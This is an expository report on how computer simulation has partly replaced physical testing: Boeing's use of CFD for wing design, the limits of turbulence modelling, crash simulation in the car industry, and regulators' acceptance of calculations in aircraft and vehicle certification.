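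According to Boeing's own account, *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009), "desperation" drove the company to use CFD. In the 1980s its engineers could not meet their drag targets by designing wings through trial and error. They turned to inverse design, in which the engineer specifies the pressures wanted on the wing and the code finds a shape that produces them. Boeing used this on the 777 and the 737 Next Generation. When inverse design failed to meet the targets for a four-engine aircraft in the 1990s, Boeing moved to optimisation, in which the code searches for the shape with the least drag across several flight conditions, and later used it on the 787.

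Boeing kept using the older equations alongside the newer ones. In 2009 it was running TRANAIR, its full-potential code, on tens of thousands of cases a year, and one of its RANS packages on thousands. TRANAIR was fast, and accurate enough for a wing at cruise.

### How many wings Boeing tested

Tinoco published a chart of the number of wings tested for each new airliner, which Ball (2008) reused in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*. In date order, the counts are 77 (for the 767), 38, 18, 11 and 11 (for the 787). The chart lists six aircraft but only five counts, so matching the middle three is partly guesswork. The 18 is probably for the 777 and the first 11 for the 737 Next Generation, which leaves 38 for the 757 or the 737-300.

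In a 2003 press release, Boeing said it had tested "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 7E7, as it then called the 787. The forecast was right. People would not usually describe 77 as "more than 50", so the two sources may have counted variants of a wing differently. The number of configurations tested fell by 86% if the 767 figure is 77, and by about 78% if it is 50.

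If the matching is right, most of the fall came before the 777 flew in 1994. According to Mani and Dorgan, the 777 was the first Boeing airliner whose design benefited from CFD from the start. Later codes were much better, but they could remove only another seven wings from testing. The number of CFD runs rose 60-fold over the period of the chart.

Boeing saved a good deal of time on each wing it did not test in the wind tunnel. A high-speed model of the 7E7 was about 2.2 metres long, with tolerances often within 0.15 millimetres, and took nearly four months to build. CFD let engineers discard weak designs and build models only of the promising ones.

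CFD caused only part of the fall. Ball lists lessons from earlier aircraft, along with CFD and tunnel tests, as sources of the 787's design. The 737 Next Generation's wing was also tightly constrained, so there were fewer shapes to try.

Boeing has occasionally skipped wind tunnel testing altogether. Since 2004 the 737 has carried small vanes on its nose to reduce separation, and therefore noise, at the base of the windscreen. Engineers designed them with CFD and ran no aerodynamic tests, then measured the noise at the pilot's ear in flight, according to *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* by Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), who both worked at Boeing. A mistake in the vanes would have done little harm, unlike a mistake in a wing.

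### Why CFD works at cruise and struggles elsewhere

At cruise the boundary layer is thin and stays attached over almost the whole aircraft, which is why the simple full-potential equations work so well there. Separated flow is harder because it depends on turbulence, and RANS does not calculate turbulence directly. It splits each velocity into an average and a fluctuation:

u = U + u′ and v = V + v′

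The average of their product is then:

average(uv) = UV + average(u′v′)

The last term is the effect of the eddies on the average flow. The averaged equations don't determine it, so the code needs a turbulence model, a set of extra formulas with constants that researchers have fitted to experiments. These formulas work well for thin attached layers and much less well where the flow has separated.

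The NASA study *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, 2012) compared calculated and measured pressures on the wing of a four-engine airliner pulling up at 2.5 times the force of gravity at its maximum design speed. The two agreed fairly well near the fuselage, where the flow was mostly attached to the wing, but less well towards the tip, where larger regions of the flow had separated.

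Take-off and landing are difficult for the same reason. The wing extends slats at the front and flaps at the back, which produce thick wakes that run into each other. CFD tended to overestimate maximum lift and the angle at which it occurs. It could also give different answers to the same problem depending on where the calculation started, as it did for lift on one test wing with the same code and grid. Engineers therefore used CFD for high lift mainly to eliminate designs and to estimate values between wind tunnel measurements. CFD was also weak at predicting buffet, the shaking that begins when separated flow becomes unsteady.

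Flow separation can cause errors in CFD predictions even near cruise. At a workshop in 2006, teams predicted how much drag a small fairing between wing and body would save. Their answers varied widely, although the profession regarded all the codes as validated. Tinoco removed the predictions that had a large separated bubble near the wing root and did not match the expected pressures. The rest agreed much better, and a NASA tunnel test in October 2007 confirmed them. This is strong evidence for CFD at cruise, because the predictions came more than a year before the test, but the result depended heavily on an expert who knew which predictions to discard.

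Tunnel measurements have errors too. The model is small, so its Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its friction, is usually much lower than in flight. The walls and the model's support also disturb the air. Boeing uses CFD to correct for these effects. One of its CFD teams spent nearly a year trying to match a test at a condition where tiny changes in speed or angle turned out to move the shock wave. Neither the CFD results nor the tunnel results were accurate enough at that condition to check the other.

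Simulation is limited by speed as well as accuracy. Engineers choosing a cruise wing need to try many shapes under a few conditions, which is expensive in a tunnel. To work out loads and control, they measure one shape under a great many conditions, and each extra measurement is cheap once the model is in the tunnel. Kraft puts the stability and control data for a military aircraft at about 2.5 million points and estimated in 2010 that calculating them one by one would take between 100 and 1,200 years. He also describes a shortcut, in which engineers simulate a few complicated manoeuvres and extract the aircraft's general behaviour from them.

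### Tunnel hours and development cost

According to Tinoco's chart, wind tunnel testing for shaping the aircraft's outer surface fell by 50%, but the chart gives no dates. The RAND Corporation's 2004 survey of the industry also found that test hours for cruise design had fallen by about half. If hours halved while the number of wings fell by 86%, engineers spent about 3.5 times as long testing each wing.

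Cruise design makes up less than 20% of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner, according to Malik and Bushnell. If it takes up the same share of wind tunnel hours, halving those hours would cut the total by at most 10%, and a rise of about 12% in other testing would cancel that. Other testing had reasons to grow, because fly-by-wire controls, systems that reduce the load on the wing in a manoeuvre, and tougher certification rules all require more data.

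Sources conflict on whether total wind tunnel testing fell. Kraft says that tunnel hours per aircraft kept growing for 30 years, although tunnels became at least four times as productive. The F-35 fighter used about as many hours as the F-22 had a decade earlier, because engineers took more data instead of finishing sooner. Several companies told him informally that they never used much of the data and kept it in case something went wrong. Malik and Bushnell, however, say that the 777 and 787 needed significantly less tunnel testing than earlier designs.

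Both may be right, since Kraft's detailed examples are military. He names commercial aircraft as one of two areas where simulation has had a large effect, because one company controls the whole process and keeps its own tools and records. Still, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan wrote in 2016 that a new wing with its flaps and controls took about a year of round-the-clock tunnel time, or nearly 8,800 hours. The 747-8, a development of an older aircraft, had used more than 3,000 hours when Aviation Week published *Boeing Finishes More Wind-Tunnel Tests On 747-8*. Boeing's total tunnel time has probably fallen since the 767, but by a much smaller proportion than the number of wings it tests.

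Less wind tunnel testing saves little money in any case. Kraft estimates that tunnel tests for a twin-engine fighter make up about 5% of the cost of all testing, and that testing is a few percent of development cost. If testing were 5% of development cost, halving the cost of tunnel tests would save about 0.13% of development cost. A large programme spends $1 million to $3 million a day, so finishing a month early would save roughly $30 million to $90 million.

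Much of the benefit to Boeing appears to have been better aircraft. At cruise, a 1% change in the ratio of lift to drag is commercially very significant. The 777's wing was both 21% thicker and faster than a wing using the 757 and 767's technology. This was a gain in design, because a thicker wing can be lighter for the same strength but is usually slower. Boeing's charts don't include a value for this gain.

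Wind tunnel closures are a poor guide to how far CFD has replaced the tunnels. NASA's Langley centre closed 22 tunnels between 1980 and 2012, but maintenance had become expensive, NASA had started charging users, and companies were designing fewer new aircraft.

### Progress against NASA's CFD Vision 2030

In 2014 a NASA-sponsored study, *CFD Vision 2030*, set out what simulation should be able to do by 2030 and a roadmap for getting there. *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD* (Spalart and Strelets, 2019) lists some of the roadmap's milestones, including better turbulence models by 2018 and, by 2020, a simulation of high lift at full flight scale that combined RANS with large-eddy simulation. *Vision 2030 Roadmap Progress and Technology Highlights for 2021* (Cary, Chawner and colleagues) reports that many of the original milestones were behind schedule. According to Aerospace America,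 the committee that tracks the roadmap delayed one computing milestone by a year and some design optimisation milestones by two years.

Since then, the most progress has been in predicting maximum lift, which sets an aircraft's stall speed. NASA's researchers have aimed to predict it within 5%. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so an error of that size shifts the predicted stall speed by about 2.5%. The researchers have relied mainly on wall-modelled large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large eddies and approximates the airflow closest to the aircraft's skin.

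*The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a NASA workshop held that May. The participants agreed that scale-resolving simulation had improved substantially on realistic aircraft shapes, but nobody had yet shown that it could predict the maximum lift of a shape that researchers had not already used to check their codes. At low angles of attack it was often worse than RANS, and it still needed experts to set up the grid. Companies were using it to answer specific questions about flight problems, but it was not ready for general design work, let alone for satisfying regulators.

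In 2016 Spalart and Venkatakrishnan expected that within a decade RANS codes would solve steady problems accurately without user intervention, even on very complex shapes. By 2025 many codes could solve the RANS equations almost exactly on simplified high-lift aircraft. The forecast was partly right, but even an exact solution of the equations still contains the errors of the turbulence model. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan had low expectations of a breakthrough in turbulence modeling.

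### Neural networks trained on simulations

A surrogate estimates a simulation's results with less computing. Engineers run the full code on a sample of shapes and conditions, then fit a formula that estimates the results in between. Kraft was already recommending this approach in 2010, with simple models for a first estimate, detailed CFD where that estimate was doubtful, and tunnel tests for whatever remained uncertain. A neural-network surrogate uses a network instead of the formula, and once trained it can estimate the pressure at every point on the surface in seconds.

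Most of the computing time then goes into producing the training data. If engineers could train a network on one in every 250 of Kraft's 2.5 million points, they would need 10,000 simulations, which would take about five months to five years at his 2010 speeds. Computers have become much faster since, so this reduction could make it practical to calculate the large tables of loads and control data that engineers still get from wind tunnels.

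A surrogate trained only on RANS results copies the errors of RANS, so its answers in separated flow would be faster but have the same faults. Training on large-eddy simulations would help, but those take a lot of computing and cover few shapes. Participants at NASA's workshop recommended using machine learning to find patterns in large collections of such simulations. They also pointed out that machine learning usually needs data from many different configurations, while most high-lift simulations had covered only a few versions of one research model. They discussed machine learning, which came after all the airliners in Boeing's chart, as an emerging technology, and expressed some concern about its lack of mathematical rigour.

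Machine learning may save more time by setting up simulations than by replacing them. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan found that preparing the geometry and the grid was still highly manual and often took more effort than solving the equations. A CAD model made for the factory can have thousands of surfaces, with gaps between them and details that do not affect the airflow. The workshop's participants suggested using AI to set up models and grids, which would leave the physics to codes that engineers already know how to check.

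## Crash simulation in the car industry

Car makers first simulated the crash of a whole car in about 1985, and by the early 1990s the large ones were using such simulations in ordinary design work. A German regulator began accepting some simulations in place of physical approval tests only in the 2020s. Between those dates, engineers simulated far more crashes than they could have staged, but they kept building prototypes. The firms with the most detailed models were not the ones that developed cars fastest.

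### The first full-car runs

Crash programs came out of weapons and nuclear safety research. In the 1970s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was developing a bomb that had to survive hitting the ground at about 40 metres a second, but it had no suitable program for simulating impacts in three dimensions. John Hallquist wrote one, DYNA3D, and the laboratory put it in the public domain in 1978, according to *The History of LS-DYNA* (Benson, 2007). Benson joined Hallquist in 1984, and they added a check to stop the simulated folds of a crumpling sheet-metal beam from passing through one another. By 1988 the laboratory had sent out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs.

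In May 1978, the software company ESI Group showed engineers in Stuttgart a simulation of a fighter plane crashing into a nuclear power station. German car makers saw that they could use the method for cars. They simulated single components, then quarters and halves of a car body, and then seven of them jointly tested two commercial programs. One of these became ESI's PAM-CRASH, which simulated a frontal crash of a complete Volkswagen Polo body in 1985 or 1986. The run took one night, so engineers could change the design in the morning and see the result the next day. Opel was also simulating whole cars by about 1985, according to *20 Years of Crash Simulation at Opel*.

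The move to routine use is harder to date. *FEM CRASH* (1988) already called such calculations essential for choosing a body structure before any prototype existed. The National Research Council's *Research Directions in Computational Mechanics* (1991) reported that car makers were increasingly using simulation for crash design, and the engineering firm TECOSIM's *History of crash tests* puts wide use in the early 1990s. That is perhaps seven years after the first full-car run, whereas CAD took 19 years to reach just over half of the 330 metalworking plants. This comparison exaggerates how much faster simulation spread, because the simulation figure covers a small number of very large firms, and large firms also adopted CAD early.

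### Larger models, same overnight run

The equation K u = f describes a structure at rest. In a crash the forces change from one instant to the next, and so does the stiffness of the metal as it folds. A crash program therefore applies Newton's second law at every node, the points where elements meet:

a = (f_ext − f_int) / m

Here a is the node's acceleration, m is its share of the car's mass, f_ext is the force from outside, such as the barrier, and f_int is the resistance of the surrounding elements. The program moves each node forward by a tiny step of time, works out the forces in the new shape, and repeats. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the errors grow until the results are meaningless:

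Δt < L / c

A BMW frontal crash model described in HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) covered 70 milliseconds in about 58,000 steps of 1.2 millionths of a second each. A step cannot be longer than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres a second, so the smallest elements could be about 6 millimetres long. Halving the length of every element in a metal sheet gives four times as many elements and twice as many steps, which makes eight times as much work for the computer. Engineers keep the increase down by using small elements only where the metal will crumple.

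Models still grew several hundredfold in twenty years. The last row of the table comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Next Wave of Crash Simulation*, which appeared some time after 2012.

| Year | Elements in a model | Run time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,555 | One night | ESI Group |
| 1988 | About 10,000 | One night on a supercomputer | *FEM CRASH* |
| 1990–91 | 15,000–20,000 | 20–80 hours on a supercomputer | Benson (elements), National Research Council (time) |
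| 2007 | 1–4 million | 12–24 hours on 12–32 processors | Benson |
| After 2012 | 3–5 million | One night | Mobility Engineering Technology |

Run times hardly fell, because engineers used most of the extra computing power to add detail, when they could have used it to get results faster. In 2014, a Cray supercomputer finished a 2.4-million-element crash model in 931 seconds on 3,000 processor cores (HPCwire, 2014). But BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) reports that a complex run at BMW still takes around 30 hours on about 300 processors. Results that arrive by the next day or so seem to be fast enough for most design work.

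The extra detail did not solve every problem. In a 1999 list quoted by Benson, the crash specialist Paul DuBois thought the main obstacle to predictive simulation was the growing use of materials other than steel. Engineers lacked good formulas for how plastics and foams deform and how brittle parts break. Many of these problems remained in 2007, and Benson added spot-weld failure to the list. Opel's engineers said in 2005, after twenty years of full-car runs, that they still could not make fully predictive simulations. CFD codes have a similar weakness in separated flow.

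### Prototypes

Early advocates argued that simulation would pay for itself by replacing crash tests. In 1991 the National Research Council estimated that a simulation cost about $100,000 and a prototype crash test $300,000 to $700,000. At those prices a firm saved money only if it ran fewer than three to seven simulations for each test it avoided, depending on the cost of the test.

DuBois made a similar estimate for the Ford Mondeo. Ford crashed 150 prototypes in Europe and the United States over a five-year development, at an average of $250,000 each, or $37.5 million in all. He thought simulation could have replaced at least 30% of them, which would have saved about $11 million. Benson used this estimate in a talk about software he had helped to write.

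Most simulations have not replaced tests. BMW ran about 90,000 for its latest 7 Series, 600 times the number of prototypes that Ford crashed for the Mondeo. Car makers typically run more than 10,000 a week, according to *Data Science and Management in Virtual Product Development*. Nobody would have paid to crash that many cars, so the great majority of these runs must be additional work, as much of the early use of NASTRAN was.

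*Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, by Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes data on 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. The number of physical prototypes per project did not show the expected fall, with no significant decrease overall. Thomke suggests that savings may have come only in projects too late for his sample, that stricter safety rules would have required even more prototypes without simulation, or that engineers built extra prototypes to check the simulations.

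Later accounts suggest that the number of prototypes fell, though not as far as the number of simulations might imply. By the time of Mobility Engineering Technology's report, General Motors and others often ran a physical test only at the end of a programme, for confirmation. BMW reorganised its development so that engineers get their first physical crash results after the production tools are made, when design changes are very expensive. But Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety, Markus Biewendt, told Automotive Testing Technology International that simulation had saved "some prototypes" while the number of load cases (kinds of crash, such as a side impact with a pole) had grown. In 2012, American insurers added one in which only a small part of the car's front hits the barrier. The number of prototypes per load case has therefore probably fallen much more than the number per car.

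### Development time

Thomke's data also show that simulation alone did little to shorten development. The first round of the research, by Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto in the mid-1980s, covered 29 projects at 20 companies. Japanese firms were nearly twice as efficient as Western ones and brought a new car to market a year sooner. Clark and Fujimoto attributed this to closer work with suppliers, overlapping stages of development, smaller teams and powerful project managers. Western firms copied many of these practices and had narrowed the gap by the early 1990s.

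By the late 1990s the gap had widened again, although Western firms now had the better software. They used solid modelling more than their Japanese competitors, and their crash models had more elements. Reusing parts from an existing model reduces engineering work, but this does not explain the gap, because the researchers adjusted engineering hours and lead time for the proportion of new parts. They also adjusted for the number of body types, the class of car and the suppliers' share of the design. The comparison of design software covers only 18 projects. Thomke thinks complacency at profitable Western firms also contributed to the gap.

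His main explanation is timing. Some Japanese firms simulated a crash within months of starting the vehicle's layout, while other firms began months later. The early models were probably poor, but building them forced designers and crash engineers to discuss problems while changes were still cheap. Thomke and Fujimoto (1998), in *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving*, call this front-loading, which means finding and solving problems earlier in development. Firms can do this by passing on what engineers learned about problems and solutions in previous projects, which requires no simulation, or by using tools such as simulation to find new problems sooner.

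In the mid-1990s some Japanese car makers cut the engineering stage from about 30 months to 20 or less. They combined front-loading with more overlap between stages and a different division of tasks, so simulation accounts for only part of the reduction. The gains seem to have come in steps. Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt (2006) interviewed 29 experts for *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* and divided the history of crash simulation at German car makers into five phases, each of which changed either productivity or the kinds of problem engineers could solve. *Collaboration between conceptual design phase, CAD-modelling and crash simulation in automotive engineering* (2026) still lists slow development, compared with other manufacturers, among the German industry's pressing challenges.

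### Why engineers kept checking

Engineers who had spent decades learning from wrecked cars had trouble accepting simulated results. Thomke found that when managers gave a team more money for simulation, expecting to save on prototypes, the team sometimes built more prototypes to verify the simulations. Some of this checking was justified, because some simulations were poor substitutes for real tests. A firm cannot know which simulations to trust until it has compared many of them with real crashes, so some spending on both is unavoidable at first. But Thomke thinks much of the duplicate spending in crash design was wasteful.

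The way firms divided the work made this harder to overcome. Western car makers employed more simulation and CAD specialists than Japanese car makers did. The specialists knew the software but were not expert designers, and they tended to separate engineers from the details of the design. Each question had to pass from the engineer to the specialist and back. Toyota preferred simpler tools that its engineers could understand and use themselves. The separate CAD departments of earlier years had the same drawback.

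BMW tried to change this in the late 1990s. It was selling fewer cars of each model and needed to develop models faster, so it wanted more teams to work in parallel, with simulated cars as their common reference. Engineers could test ideas in simulation and drop bad ones early, before committing much money. BMW had to reorganise how its groups worked together and change habits that had served it well.

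Engineers sometimes reject simulation software for reasons other than attachment to the old ways. Leonardi (2009), in *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, observed engineers at a major car maker as it introduced a new simulation program. They rejected it even though they favoured the change it was meant to bring about and the program was helpful, according to Northwestern University's *Why Do Workers Reject New Technologies?* Leonardi traces the rejection to a mismatch between the impression engineers got of the program from managers, colleagues and customers and the one they got from using it. For example, an engineer who has heard that a program will save time may give up on it when it proves slow to set up, even if its real advantage is better analysis. On this account, managers can cause a rejection by promising the wrong benefit.

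Leonardi's later book, *Car Crashes without Cars*, shows that a program can also change after a firm adopts it. It describes engineers at an American car company who reorganised their work as they developed and used a simulation technology, and how that reorganisation then led to changes in the technology.

### Approval tests and safety ratings

In Europe a car maker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model, and the rules for frontal and side impact describe physical crashes. In February 2026 BMW announced that it was the first car maker to replace some of the physical approval tests in Germany with simulations. By then it had spent about twenty years checking its simulations against physical crashes. Since 2024 its specialists had reviewed the legal test procedures to find where an equivalent method could apply. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the new method, and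 then the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) recognised it. BMW says this lets it replace "a whole series" of crash tests, but it has not named them, and other tests still require a physical car.

American car makers certify their own cars, so no authority has to accept a simulation before a model goes on sale. A manufacturer can therefore rely on simulation to decide that a car meets the frontal and side impact standards. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars and crashes them to check that they comply, and the manufacturer risks a recall if its car fails.

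Safety-rating bodies differ in their use of simulation. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars, began using manufacturers' simulations in 2024, starting with far-side impacts, in which the car is hit on the side away from the occupant. Its 2026 rules extend them to frontal crashes with occupants of different sizes. In both cases Euro NCAP first compares the manufacturer's model with physical tests. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety expected its crash tests to remain physical, according to Nash's *Virtual simulation won't change full-scale crash tests, says IIHS*. A rating body can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help, but to simulate the crash it would need the manufacturer's model of the car and a way to check that the model matched the cars being built.

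## Aircraft certification: when regulators accept a calculation in place of a test

Aviation regulators began accepting simulated seat crashes in 2003, more than twenty years before BMW replaced some of its physical approval tests in Germany with simulations. Regulators have accepted calculations mainly for changes to already-tested designs. The maker of an all-new airliner still has to load a real airframe in a rig and spend a year or more on test flights.

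### How an airliner gets its certificate

An airliner needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval of its design. The FAA issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the European Union. The American technical rules for large aircraft are Part 25, and the European ones, CS-25, follow much the same numbering. The manufacturer and the regulator agree which rules apply and whether the manufacturer will show compliance with each by test, calculation or both. Keith Button wrote in Aerospace America in 2022 that there are hundreds or thousands of requirements, and that flying all the necessary manoeuvres typically takes 12 to 18 months.

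The wording of a rule affects how easily a calculation can replace a test. The rule on structural strength allows calculation if the method is reliable. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires manufacturers to check their load calculations against flight measurements unless they can show that the method is reliable. But *Vibration and buffeting* (2023), the American rule on vibration in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a demonstration in flight. A manufacturer that wants to use a calculation instead needs an equivalent safety finding, a decision by the regulator that another method is just as safe.

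### Strength: calculation backed by tests

In the United States, an airframe must carry its limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load without breaking. A wing with a limit load of 2.5 times the force of gravity has an ultimate load of 3.75 times. The strength rule, 14 CFR 25.307, *Proof of structure*, allows calculation only for structures like those "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable".

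According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), the intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s. That was before finite element analysis, so the FAA never had to decide whether to accept calculation in principle. The agency considers relying on tests alone impractical in most cases. An ultimate-load test often bends the structure permanently, so engineers can apply only a few of the many critical loads to each specimen and have to check the rest by calculation.

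The FAA considers finite element models of complex aircraft structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. How much new testing it expects depends on how far the design departs from one already tested at full scale.

| Structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| New: different materials or design concepts from those already tested | Calculation, plus new tests up to limit and ultimate load |
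| Similar: comparable materials and concepts | Calculation validated by earlier tests, plus limited new testing |
| Derivative: nearly identical | Calculation backed by earlier tests |

A heavier version of an existing aircraft may need no new tests if it has thicker parts and larger fasteners in the same arrangement, but it may need some if the rib spacing changes.

Tests need a margin for error too. The specimen may happen to be stronger than the parts that go into service, so a manufacturer that uses tests alone for a part that carries flight loads with no backup has to allow for variation in the material. For metal, it can do this by raising the test loads by 15%.

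### Seats: small changes to a tested design

In a dynamic seat test, the manufacturer straps a dummy into the seat and suddenly decelerates both. Instruments measure the load on the dummy's spine and the severity of any blow to its head. The FAA (2005) describes how these tests helped the industry move from seats designed for 9g to ones designed for 16g.

When the FAA proposed the test for small aircraft in December 1986, it said there was too little data to allow calculation instead, but worded the rule so that it could allow this later. A consortium of companies, universities and government bodies then developed a method, which the FAA adopted as guidance in May 2003. In a 2012 presentation, the FAA said it expected use of the guidance to be "evolutionary" while it and the industry learned more about the modelling.

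The FAA's current guidance is *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018, last amended in November 2024). A manufacturer can use simulation to choose the worst case for a physical test, or to replace a test when it modifies a seat that has already passed. Significant changes to how the seat attaches to the floor still require new tests.

The FAA distinguishes validation from calibration, which means adjusting a model until it matches a test. Calibration gives no assurance that the model will correctly predict a test nobody has run. The FAA will not accept a model validated only against another model. Tests of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one. Unless the FAA and the manufacturer agree otherwise, the peak loads that a seat model predicts for the floor, belts and spine must be within 10% of the measured values.

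The FAA then adds a margin. The spine load may not exceed 1,500 pounds, but repeated tests of the same seat cushion typically vary by about 125 pounds either way. The FAA treats that 250-pound spread as six standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 42 pounds. For 95% confidence that the true load is below the limit, the result must be no higher than:

1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

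The same method lowers the limit on the head injury score from 1,000 to 890.

This margin covers the variation between tests but not the error of the model. For an older type of dummy, the FAA also subtracts the amount by which the model underestimated the load in validation, but it doesn't do this for a newer type. A model that predicted 1,260 pounds where the test measured 1,400 would be just within the 10% tolerance. If it underestimated the load on a modified seat by the same 140 pounds, it could predict 1,430 when the real load was 1,570, which is over the limit.

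The manufacturer must revalidate the model if it changes the software version or the computer. This gives engineers a reason to keep using old software for certification after they have switched to better software for design.

### Antenna fairings: one rule shown by CFD

Airlines often have satellite antennas added to the top of the fuselage, under a smooth fairing called a radome. A typical one is about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and a third of a metre high, judging by the generic example in Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues' *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*. They say manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s.

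Rule 25.251(b) requires the aircraft to be free of excessive vibration up to its dive speed, which is higher than airline pilots are allowed to fly. The research airliner that Bekemeyer and colleagues use as an example cruises at Mach 0.85, may fly at up to Mach 0.89 and has a dive speed of Mach 0.96. A new fairing could create shock waves or separated flow that shake the fuselage or tail. The manufacturer of the original aircraft has already done the dive test, so the firm adding the fairing only has to show that the earlier result still holds.

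EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024) and the draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* call for nearly the same evidence. The applicant can combine a comparison with approved designs, a CFD study of the airflow, a calculation of how the structure would respond, and test flights at lower speeds. The applicant must validate the CFD, preferably against flight data, on a similar fairing at speeds up to the dive speed. The regulator must agree to the validation cases in advance, so the applicant can't choose only the ones that came out well. The people running the software must also show that they are qualified.

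If the similar fairing produces no strong shocks or separated flow, the applicant must also validate the CFD on a shape that produces them, because otherwise a code that always predicted smooth flow would pass validation.

Once EASA accepts the analysis, the applicant can skip both the dive test and the flight to maximum operating speed. The FAA's draft would drop only the dive test. According to EASA's *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)*, when EASA consulted on its first general finding, Embraer objected that an applicant might argue that a comparison with similar designs was enough. The 2024 version still allows "any suitable combination" of the methods, so the safeguard against this is EASA's judgement of each case.

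CFD covers only a small part of the approval. In *Installation of Antennas on Large Aeroplanes* (2025), EASA lists 26 paragraphs of CS-25 that may apply. Bekemeyer and colleagues say that bird strike, vibration, heat and the failure of individual parts, rather than the steady force of the air, usually determine the design of the antenna assembly.

| Hazard | Why steady-flow CFD is not enough | Other evidence |
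|---|---|---|
| Bird strike | The impact is a sudden load that depends on how the fairing breaks | Tests, or calculation based on tests of similar structures |
| Vibration | CFD can find the source in the airflow but not how the structure responds | A structural response calculation, with a separate check for a damaged, unbalanced engine |
| Fatigue | Cracks can grow over many flights from holes cut in the pressurised skin | A crack-growth calculation, followed by inspections in service |

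The European rule on bird strike requires tests of "sufficiently representative structures of similar design", as quoted in Runway Girl Network's *FAA offers explicit guidance on bird strike* (2014). Fatigue also depends heavily on calculation, but airlines inspect aircraft in service and can find a crack that has grown faster than predicted. An error in a bird strike calculation might not be discovered until a bird hits the aircraft.

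### How long acceptance took

The lag depends on what counts as acceptance. The table uses the first time a regulator accepted a calculation in place of a test of the same kind. It includes car crashes for comparison.

| Calculation | Routine use by engineers | First acceptance | Lag | What applicants still test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of an airframe | 1970s | Allowed since the early 1940s if reliable | None on paper | Any new type of structure |
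| Seat crash | Early 1990s, in cars | 2003 | About 10 years | The original seat |
| Airflow around an antenna fairing | 1990s to 2000s | Early 2000s | 10 years at most | The original aircraft |
| Car crash, for German approval | Early 1990s | 2020s | About 30 years | Other crash types |

The dates of routine use are approximate, and the date for seats comes from large car makers. Seat makers probably started later, so their lag was probably shorter.

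General guidance came later than the first approvals. EASA proposed its first general finding on fairings in April 2016, more than a decade after the early cases. In its draft guidance, on its website by June 2026, the FAA wrote that analysis tools "may now be used" for such modifications, although it had already accepted CFD for fairings on the Airbus A330-200 and Boeing 737-8. Growing demand seems to have prompted some of the guidance. Avionics News (2019) quotes the FAA as saying that a significant increase in antenna projects led it to standardise their structural requirements.

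For new designs, the lag between makers using a calculation and regulators accepting it in place of a test is open-ended. Aircraft makers have used finite element analysis for more than fifty years but still have to test a new type of structure. The FAA's draft also still calls for makers of new airliners to fly them to their dive speed.

### What blocks wider use

The first obstacle is that nobody knows the calculations' margin of error in many of the situations that manufacturers must certify. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford University, told Button that the predictions are often not accurate enough to replace flight tests. For minimum take-off speed, he said, the usual RANS method and the more accurate large-eddy simulation can differ by 10% to 15% in the maximum lift they predict. The National Academies conclude that a computed result has limited value if nobody can put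 bounds on its uncertainty.

Alonso co-wrote *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery, 2021), a 20-year vision published by NASA that includes a programme of research on uncertainty. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, published a recommended practice, *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021). Under this practice, applicants should justify, with the same confidence as if they had flown the test, why their results are adequate despite possible errors.

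Regulators and manufacturers have not agreed on how to measure confidence in a calculation. Suppose a calculation finds that a bracket is 1.15 times as strong as it needs to be, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the minimum of 1, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the bracket is strong enough is 99.4%. The bracket would pass if the regulator required 95% or 99% confidence, but not 99.9%. The FAA has settled on 95% for the variation between seat tests, but there is no equivalent for most calculations about flight.

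Data for validating models is also scarce. Bekemeyer and colleagues point out that industry tests usually aim to validate the final product, and give less attention to the models behind it or to the uncertainty of the test. It is unclear how far data from one aircraft can validate a model of the next. The public data sets they suggest come from wind tunnels and simplified research shapes, not from airliners in flight. Firms that modify other companies' aircraft may not have access to the manufacturer's data, as EASA notes in its guidance on antennas.

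Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work for Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, set their challenge problem in 2025 to make progress on these questions. Participants calculate the air loads on a fairing at set flight conditions, the resulting forces at its nine attachment points, and whether the attachments are strong enough. They must also say how confident they are in their answer. The organisers list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask participants to deal with ten, including the error from applying a model validated on one flow to a different one. Regulators already accept analysis for such fairings, so the purpose is to develop methods for harder cases.

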